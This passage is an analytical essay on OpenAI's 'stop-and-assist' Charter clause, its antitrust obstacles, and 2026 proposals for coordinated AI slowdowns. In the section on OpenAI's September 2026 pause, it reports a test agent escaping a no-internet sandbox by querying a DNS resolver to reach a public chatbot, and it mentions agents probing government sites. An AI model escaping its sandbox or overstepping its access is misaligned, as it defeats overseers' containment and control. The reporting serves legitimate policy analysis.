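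The example also shows how much OpenAI was offering. At 51 percent, it would give up its own attempt to assist a project with a 49 percent chance of not succeeding within two years. Waiting for more certainty would make a mistake less likely but leave less time for the precautions the clause is meant to allow.

Once a project qualifies, OpenAI must "stop competing" with it and "start assisting" it. Stopping could mean ending its own AGI research, withdrawing products, or only staying out of the other project's way. Assisting could mean sending money, staff, computing power or safety research. People often call the commitment "merge and assist", but the Charter doesn't mention a merger. The kind of help matters because help with safety would make the leading project more careful, while help with capabilities would bring AGI sooner and could use up the time that OpenAI had given the project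 by standing aside.

OpenAI left all this to "case-by-case agreements", so it would negotiate the terms when it was already behind, with a rival that might not need its help. The Charter doesn't specify how long OpenAI would have to stand aside, or whether it could start competing again if the leader became reckless.

It names no judge, which in practice leaves the decision to OpenAI. Under the 2025 terms that OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General, the board of its for-profit company must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A decision to yield would seem to fall under that rule, since the clause appears under the Charter's heading on long-term safety. OpenAI could still argue that closing down its main business is more than a safety issue. (80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the restructuring, describes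 the commitment as still binding; whether anyone could enforce it is another question.)

The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead is blunter about the drafting. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), he writes that people who worry about OpenAI moving the goalposts should first notice that "no goalposts exist". That is a slight overstatement, because two years and even odds is a rough threshold, but an outsider could hardly prove that OpenAI had crossed it.

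### Amodei's demand and Microsoft's veto

Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, pushed for the clause, according to more than 200 pages of his notes. The New Yorker used the notes for an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Tech Brew summarizes the reporting, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage on what happened next.

In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. It had promised that any profits above a cap would go to its nonprofit. Fortune (2019) reported that the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and that OpenAI wouldn't disclose Microsoft's. Altman agreed to a ranked list of safety demands from Amodei, which had preserving the stop-and-assist clause at the top. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger.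 He recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

According to the same account, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

Most of the story comes from Amodei's side, and he now runs one of OpenAI's closest competitors. But his notes are better evidence than a memory seven years later would be, and Altman did not deny the story in his answer. So the provision seems likely to have existed, but how the conversation went is less certain.

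Amodei's 80 percent is too high as a reading of the text. Even with the veto, OpenAI could have stopped competing with a leader and lent it researchers or computing power. But a merger would be the most complete form of help, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to refuse one, since it was paying for a share in OpenAI's success. OpenAI told investors in its for-profit company that the Charter's principles took precedence over profit, but then gave one of them a say over the decision in which putting those principles first would cost the most.

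The merger veto is separate from the better-known "AGI clause", which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The AGI clause did not determine whether OpenAI would yield to a rival. It appears to have ended in April 2026 (Willison, 2026).

### Why a promise to yield should slow a race

Suppose two companies both expect that whoever builds AGI first will gain nearly everything. Each month a company spends on testing raises its chance of losing. The company that is behind is under more pressure, because skipping tests may be its easiest way to catch up. The leader can see this, so it skips some of its own tests to stay ahead.

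Suppose the second company has promised to yield, and the leader believes the promise. The second company gains little by skipping tests to catch up, because it expects to stop anyway. If the leader is six months ahead, it can take as long as it needs to finish its safety work, even more than six months, without this rival overtaking it.

The promise is believable only if the company making it can accept losing the race to build AGI. OpenAI tried to make this possible by stating in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. Felstead also cites a formal model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which hostility between competitors is itself a danger.

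The clause might also reward careful behavior, since only a safety-conscious project would receive OpenAI's help. But it also gives projects a reason to hurry, because whoever first came within two years of AGI would lose a competitor and gain that competitor's resources. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since the concern it states in the Charter is about a race in the late stages of development. That would be reasonable if careless work does the most harm in those stages.

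A larger weakness is that OpenAI can promise only for itself. If one of five companies stops competing and helps the leader, the leader still has three rivals. The clause would work best in a two-company race, or if most developers adopted it.

### Secrets, distrust and money

OpenAI would first have to know that somebody else was ahead. Companies keep their best models private for months, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022. A company might also exaggerate its progress to attract investors or get OpenAI's help, or hide it to avoid regulation. Sharing detailed research plans would help, but competition law treats such plans as commercially sensitive, so competitors who share them can break the law.

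Even with good information, OpenAI would have to trust the people running the leading project. Amodei, who wanted the clause more than anyone else on record, wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" and left in 2020 with several colleagues to start a competitor. If people who had worked together could not agree on who was safe, laboratories with no shared history seem unlikely to. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how each laboratory may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. A clause that applies only to "value-aligned" rivals does not change that belief.

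Investors and employees who own shares would lose most of the value of their stakes if OpenAI stopped competing. OpenAI promises in the Charter to "minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders, but that was easier when it had few products and no investment from Microsoft. If OpenAI told its best researchers to help a company they disliked, some would probably leave to join or found a third company, which would then compete with the company OpenAI was helping.

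The leader also may not want the help. Taking in hundreds of people from a rival would slow it down and put its secrets at risk. OpenAI wouldn't even supply future models to Cursor under its new owner, and handing over a nearly finished AGI would take far more trust than supplying those models. A merger has come up once, though not under the clause. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that OpenAI's board approached Amodei about combining the two companies after it removed Altman in 2023, but the idea didn't get far.

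The promise still has some value despite these difficulties. A company that has publicly said it would yield will find it harder to justify racing recklessly, and its employees can quote the promise back to it. But the clause requires OpenAI to recognize a leader, trust it and overrule its own investors, and it requires the leader to welcome OpenAI's help, all within about two years.

### One project instead of two

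If the clause worked as intended, the result would conflict with the Charter's promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Combining the two leading projects would end the race between them, but it would also put both teams and their computing power under one management. Customers who disliked that company's rules would have one fewer alternative, and the public would lose a competitor whose results it could compare with the leader's.

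OpenAI could reply that AGI will concentrate power anyway. If a rival is about to build it and keep it, OpenAI's help adds little to that rival's power and may make the system safer. This is a good reply when the leader is far ahead. When the top two companies are close, the second is the main check on the first, and the pressure to skip tests is strongest. The clause would therefore improve safety most in the same situation where it would concentrate power most.

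One remedy is shared governance, in which OpenAI would help only in return for seats on the leader's board, outside audits, or a public body's approval before the system is used. The case-by-case agreements could include any of these terms. OpenAI would have to secure them before handing anything over, because afterward it would have nothing left to bargain with. But a board shared by two companies wouldn't give the public a vote, so the terms would also have to give governments or the public a direct role.

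Another remedy is to spread the benefits, for example through the Windfall Clause. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, suggest that each company could sign a contract with a trust that collects the donated profits on behalf of humanity. They think this carries little risk of breaking competition law, especially if companies don't agree among themselves to join. OpenAI's cap on returns had a similar purpose. In 2019 the company argued that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. It has since dropped the cap.

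Sharing governance is a better remedy than sharing money, because money doesn't let anyone overrule the company that controls AGI. The Charter makes general promises to benefit everyone and avoid unduly concentrating power, but it doesn't specifically require either remedy when OpenAI stops competing with another project and starts assisting it.

By late 2026 OpenAI's leaders were giving more weight to the other side of this conflict. Altman and Brockman defended competition in OpenAI's November statement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also wanted laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits would slow every company but leave them all in business.

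### Why helping a rival might be illegal

OpenAI's lawyers might object if it decided to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Competition law exists largely to prevent rival companies from agreeing not to compete, and OpenAI's promise in the clause is very close to such an agreement.

Hua and Belfield assessed the clause against Article 101 of the EU's treaty, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Article 101 applies to American companies if their agreements affect European markets, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

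The clause is probably lawful if only OpenAI makes the promise, because a promise by one company isn't an agreement. But it would slow a race most if every developer made it. If competitors responded with similar clauses, regulators could treat the public statements as a shared understanding. In a 2016 investigation, the European Commission took the preliminary view that shipping companies had broken competition rules by announcing future price increases, without direct contact between them. Companies could also break the law as soon as they reached an understanding, even if nobody came close to AGI. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause, which is sensible legal advice but rules out the most obvious way to make it effective.

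Carrying out the promise also raises legal problems. OpenAI could lawfully slow down or move its researchers to safety work if it truly acted alone, but even discussing the timing with the leader could turn this into an agreement. If OpenAI instead joined the leader in a research project, the two would probably need an exemption.

The EU automatically exempts some joint research. Under the version of the exemption that Hua and Belfield analyzed, which the EU replaced in 2023, competitors improving an existing technology qualified only if their combined market share was at most 25 percent. The leading AI companies might well exceed that. For a completely new product, the companies could qualify at any market share unless they eliminated competition in innovation.

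Companies that don't qualify can still defend an agreement on its merits. They have to prove that it brings real gains, that no less restrictive option would achieve them, that consumers receive a fair share, and that effective competition remains. OpenAI and its partner would argue that the gain is safer AI. They would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, but regulators normally assume that rivalry gives consumers better products.

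Hua and Belfield call the requirement that competition survive a catch-22. The agreement is more likely to be legal if more competitors remain, but then it does less to end the race. They also find cooperation most suspect when both companies could have built the technology alone, when they join forces shortly before launch, and when nobody else is a serious competitor. These conditions nearly match the situation for which OpenAI wrote the clause.

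They suggest cooperating early, leaving some capable competitors outside, and moving the yielding company's researchers into safety work instead of dismissing them. They admit that leaving competitors in the race contradicts the clause's main objective. Moving the researchers into safety work seems the best of these ideas, because it also avoids speeding up the leader.

American law has a similar rule in Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Felstead argues that the promise to assist creates the problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it can't help a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent makes an agreement. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing any benefits.

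Safety may not be a defense even where courts weigh an agreement's benefits. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety defense when the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside the agreement, but a company that misjudged how the court would rule could owe triple damages.

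There are partial ways around this. A US statute protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal, but it excludes agreements that restrict output (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). It might therefore cover OpenAI's help to a rival but not its withdrawal from the race. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, ProMarket notes, though clearance doesn't rule out a later case. According to Just Security, these reviews often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. A clause that gives two years' warning would probably leave enough time. But the department reviews specific proposals, and OpenAI would have none until a rival had agreed to accept its help.

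### Pausing together instead

Developers could also slow a race without any of them giving up. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, which Felstead sets out in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model, stops developing and releasing similar ones, and publishes no related research.
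3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

This design avoids several weaknesses of the clause. A failed test starts the pause, so nobody has to forecast when a rival will build AGI or judge whether its values are good. The companies remain separate, which concentrates power much less. The scheme also has a stated way to end.

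The main disadvantage of a pause is that nearly everyone has to take part. OpenAI could honor its clause with one willing partner, but a pause fails if a single capable developer secretly continues. Anthropic accepted this in a 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, writing that a pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries and that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It also wanted rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which OpenAI left open in the Charter. A 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause without such rules. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

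Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and the legal risk depends on which one developers choose.

| Version | What developers commit to | US antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable; courts could condemn it automatically |
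| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells each when to pause | Easier to defend, but still resembles coordination |
| Legal requirement | Obeying the law | None |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The legally safest voluntary pause is therefore the least likely to work. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes that a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The paper argues that courts might weigh the benefits of such a rule, but it doesn't claim that they would uphold it.

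The legal risk became concrete in September 2026. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reported that Altman had hinted at a pact between the leading companies on safety risks, and that Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

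AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argued that companies already had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

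The suspicion is reasonable, because companies could use an agreement to slow down to protect their lead and their prices. A broad exemption would give them too much. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a stated level of danger, which would remove most of the legal problem without letting the companies write the terms. When he wrote in June 2026, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

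## Has the clause been triggered, and what has replaced it?

By December 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier developer and had never publicly invoked the stop-and-assist clause, though at least one critic thought it should have. OpenAI's best defense is that when several companies are about equally close to AGI, none of them may have a better-than-even chance of building it first. By then, OpenAI and its rivals had begun to talk about slowing down together instead of yielding to one another.

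### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when it briefly approached Anthropic, as Palazzolo reported. OpenAI's board had just removed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

This was a poor test of the clause, which calls for a company that has fallen behind to give way to the leader. If either company was ahead in autumn 2023, it was probably OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 in March, when Anthropic was only beginning to deploy Claude. OpenAI's directors were trying to solve a leadership crisis when they asked Anthropic, a smaller competitor, to join them, and nothing suggests that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

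The episode is more useful as evidence about who would decide. A decision to yield would presumably fall to OpenAI's board, which lost control of the company in 2023 within a week of replacing one executive. Telling the whole company to stop competing would be a much bigger decision, and directors who remember 2023 might reasonably doubt that they could enforce it.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have yielded

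In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI had met its own Charter's condition for it to stop competing. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarizes the two premises. The first is that Altman's predictions of when AGI would arrive had been getting earlier and now pointed to about two years, within the period the Charter sets. The second is that another developer was ahead, because public rankings of AI models put OpenAI's best GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

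The argument relies on Altman's own forecast, which OpenAI can't easily dismiss as outsiders' hype. But that forecast is about when AGI will arrive, while the Charter's example is about one project's chance of success. Suppose Altman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will build AGI within two years. That total includes OpenAI's own chance. Even if Anthropic had half of it, its chance of getting there first would be 25 percent.

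The rankings are even weaker evidence. They compare released models, and companies keep their strongest models unreleased for months. The order also changes quickly, and by late October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led one of the main indexes. If OpenAI had to assist whichever company topped a ranking, it might have to change partners several times a year. A model can also lead by a few points while all the models are far from AGI.

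Having two companies ahead is also a problem, because the clause commits OpenAI to assisting a single project. If OpenAI had joined Anthropic in March, Google would have faced a stronger competitor and might well have sped up.

The argument therefore fails as a reading of the clause, but it does better as a criticism of OpenAI. According to daily.dev, its author wanted to show the gap between idealistic founding principles and economic incentives. OpenAI wrote a promise whose condition it could evaluate in private, and the Charter doesn't require it to explain why the condition is unmet. A company that expected to honor the promise could publish a yearly estimate of each rival's chances. The estimates would be rough, but outsiders could dispute them.

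### Applying the trigger in December 2026

OpenAI would have to decide whether any rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" before estimating that rival's chances. Anthropic is probably the strongest candidate. OpenAI could object that nobody qualifies, and could cite its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

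But a project can be safety-conscious without having solved alignment. If the clause covered only developers that had solved it, they would hardly need OpenAI's help with safety. We can therefore suppose that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify.

The probability is harder. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, a provisional figure that Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. To turn this into the chance that one particular company gets there first, multiply it by that company's share of the race:

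chance that a company wins = chance that anyone succeeds in time × chance that this company is first, if anyone succeeds

Dividing 65 percent equally among three developers gives each about 22 percent, which is less than half of what the Charter's example requires. To pass 50 percent, one company would need a share of about 77 percent (0.50 ÷ 0.65).

| Chance that anyone builds AGI in time | Chance for each of three equal developers | Share one developer needs to pass 50 percent |
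|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | Impossible |
| 65% | 22% | 77% |
| 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 90% | 30% | 56% |
| 100% | 33% | Just over 50% |

If "success" means finishing first, OpenAI would never have to yield in a tied race, however close AGI was. Even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years, three equal developers would each have only a 33 percent chance of success, and two would each have exactly 50 percent, which is not better than even.

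Legg's figure is only an illustration. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, whereas the Charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter's standard seems harder to reach, which would lower the estimate. But the Charter's example allows two years, compared with about 13 months for Legg's deadline, which would raise it. It isn't clear which adjustment is larger.

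One way a rival could cross the threshold is by pulling away from the other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If this process works much better at one company than at the others, a small lead could become a decisive one within months. OpenAI would then reach the trigger late, perhaps with far less than two years left to help.

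The number of competitors also matters. If two of three equal developers merged and kept their combined share, they would have a 43 percent chance using Legg's figure, which is still below the threshold. If the chance that somebody succeeds were 80 percent, the merged company would have a 53 percent chance and would pass the threshold.

The largest change comes from reading "success" differently. The Charter doesn't say that the rival has to finish first, so success could mean building AGI within two years even if others do too. If the three developers' chances were independent, each would need about a 30 percent chance for a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, because 1 − 0.70³ is about 0.65. If they would either all succeed or all fail, each would have the full 65 percent chance.

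Real developers are probably closer to succeeding or failing together, because they use similar methods and share the biggest uncertainty, which is how hard AGI is to build. If so, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both already have more than a 50 percent chance of success. But OpenAI's chance would be about as high, so neither rival would clearly have come close to AGI "before we do", as the clause requires.

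As of December 2026, the clause had probably not been triggered, mainly because no rival was clearly ahead, though someone with access to the companies' unreleased models might conclude otherwise. This is more a criticism of the clause than a vindication of OpenAI, since three careful companies could race each other to AGI without the clause obliging any of them to help the others.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

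OpenAI left the clause out of the principles it published in April 2026. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have since made other promises about slowing down, many of which depend on everyone else slowing down too.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and that its research institute would help build systems for a credible slowdown. Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The day before the June post, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules".

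A promise to slow down if rivals do is much easier to keep than a promise to yield to a rival, because Anthropic wouldn't lose its place in the race if everyone slowed down at the same time. But if every company promises to slow down once the others do, they can all keep their word without any of them slowing down. One company still has to go first, or a government has to make them all slow down together.

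Matching also requires each company to know what the others are doing. Amodei tried to address this in his September plan, which has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

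This order makes sense, since no one can rely on a limit that can't be checked. It also meant that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in September was to let others watch it more closely, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than being slow.

In November it went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that a law include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, along with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and rules on the pace of the whole industry. Anthropic would meanwhile wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It was also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve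 the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and adds that no particular security incident prompted it.

These are real restraints, because Anthropic adopted them without waiting for anyone. But Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The gap between that and the 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise on its own. If a company produced a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of its research for about 15 percent of that time, and a 60-day wait for about two-thirds.

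Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might feel differently if competitors didn't share the 60 days.

Amodei still rejects stopping altogether. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes of this last belief, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this promise goes further than anything in OpenAI's Charter, because it depends on what Anthropic believes and not on rivals. But Amodei doesn't describe the evidence that would change Anthropic's view.

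### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI did briefly stop on its own. On September 20, an agent it was testing on an information-search task got out of an environment without internet access. The agent had found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to query a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also stopped running its most capable models.

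This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and on August 18 OpenAI announced better security for its test environments. As Kahn points out, the new escape suggests those improvements weren't enough.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It restarted on October 1, after an 11-day pause (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). On October 23, OpenAI announced that training was running again and said it had tightened security and barred internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

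The dates are a little confusing. Eleven days before October 1 is September 20, the day of the escape, but Condon says OpenAI decided to halt on September 25, a few hours after it disclosed other incidents. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI had already stopped training when Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23, two days before the company told the public.

Altman told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past", and said that OpenAI would do so again. He could have pointed to the July pause and to Astra, a model OpenAI had begun to slow down in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. According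 to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), his proposed remedy was common national and international standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping human oversight.

Taken literally, Altman's standard is far stricter than the stop-and-assist clause. No developer can show that its next model carries zero risk of catastrophe, so a company that accepted no risk would have to stop training now. He presumably meant that progress does not justify such a risk. That is a good principle, but OpenAI would still need a numerical limit, or some other test, to know when to stop.

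The September pause does show that OpenAI will accept some competitive disadvantage for safety without a promise from anyone else. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported, and losing 11 days matters in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. But OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own controls, much as a factory stops a production line after an accident. Its rivals didn't have to stop, and OpenAI decided when the repair was good enough. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI will stop when its own systems fail, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop because the whole field was moving too fast.

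### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading companies had already asked for help with that larger problem. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement asking the US government to back an international effort on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI building better AI. The number of signatories later grew to 1,171.

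The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that they didn't call for anyone to pause or slow down now. They reasoned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need more time. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone because competition is so intense, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist.

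The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement. With support from senior leaders and the companies themselves, it is hard to dismiss as a protest against management, but this support also raises the question of why the people in charge needed to ask. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

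Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was locked in a deadly race and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI had promised in 2018 to do just that, at least if a careful project was ahead of it. By endorsing the July statement, OpenAI accepted a description of the industry in which such a promise has little effect.

The government has given the signers only part of what they wanted. Condon reported that in September President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei credits the White House with an incident hotline to China and with an accord in favor of embedded evaluators across the industry. Evaluators and a hotline would help people notice a dangerous acceleration but wouldn't slow it down.

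OpenAI also wants governments to help. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, says that pacing the frontier should combine joint action by laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI promised that concrete proposals on pacing would follow soon.

### The proposal for shared limits

On November 30, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold.

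OpenAI justifies both building AI and limiting it by saying that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future. This joins access and safety more ambitiously than its hedged 2015 promise to spread AI only as broadly as was safe. On the newer view, a more capable system would, past a certain point, leave people with less power, so holding it back would serve both aims.

OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki had suggested it as a shared measure about a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next,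 then divides one by that average. If the average is one in eight, the perplexity is 8, and the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

Perplexity has advantages for a treaty or an industry agreement. A developer can calculate it during training, before the model can do any harm, and it changes smoothly instead of jumping when a model passes an exam. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has.

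But a developer can make a model more dangerous without improving its perplexity much, by training it to carry out long tasks or giving it better tools. Perplexity scores are comparable only if every company tests its models on the same text and divides it into pieces in the same way. Perplexity is also an awkward basis for limiting how capable AI may become relative to people, because a person's skill at guessing the next word reveals little about their intelligence.

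OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, because safeguards don't help much if nobody can tell what a model is doing. But a perplexity score doesn't measure how well people can monitor a model, so somebody would have to work out the perplexity at which monitoring starts to fail. The answer for one company's model might be wrong for another's.

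The larger gaps are in the agreement itself. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In a commentary the next day, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That's a bit unfair, because critics now usually have to show that a model is dangerous, and a duty to demonstrate safeguards would make developers show that it was safe enough. But until somebody sets a number for the limit, every model OpenAI might build complies. The stop-and-assist clause at least gave an example of what would trigger it, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

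Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather there be no superintelligence than one that takes the future out of people's hands, and that other frontier laboratories should commit to the same. In 2018, OpenAI said it could accept somebody else building AGI. Accepting that nobody builds superintelligence is a larger sacrifice for humanity but perhaps an easier one for a company, since no competitor would gain by it.

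### How much time would be enough?

An evaluator inside a company could use the company's records to check a speed limit like Amodei's, such as a 60-day wait, without measuring intelligence. But a company that respects every waiting period can still eventually reach any level of capability. A capability limit like OpenAI's would stop the company at a given level until it had adequate safeguards, if people could agree on what that level was.

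Whether either would be enough depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that many years are necessary. He argues that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so slowing down in the US won't be enough without an international agreement.

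He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. Lifland's plan partly addresses this fear, since the pause would end if the talks failed, but it depends on American officials recognizing failure before China had caught up.

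Neither side can prove its estimate, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. Amodei's argument relies heavily on his optimism, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei does argue reasonably that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. He writes that the models of that year were too weak to deceive or scheme in ways that researchers could study, while current models provide many examples. But this doesn't explain why a year or two would be enough.

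### Yielding to one rival or slowing down together

| Promise | What sets it off | Who slows down | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause (2018) | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI alone | Who decides, and what assistance means |
| Anthropic's conditional pause (2026) | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Anthropic, once they do | Who goes first |
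| OpenAI's safety pause (September 2026) | OpenAI's own controls fail | OpenAI alone | How outsiders can check the repair |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November 2026) | Anthropic has a new frontier model | Anthropic now; everyone, if a law follows | Whether 14 days achieves much |
| OpenAI's shared limits (November 2026) | A model reaches an agreed threshold | Everyone who agrees | Thresholds, checking and penalties |

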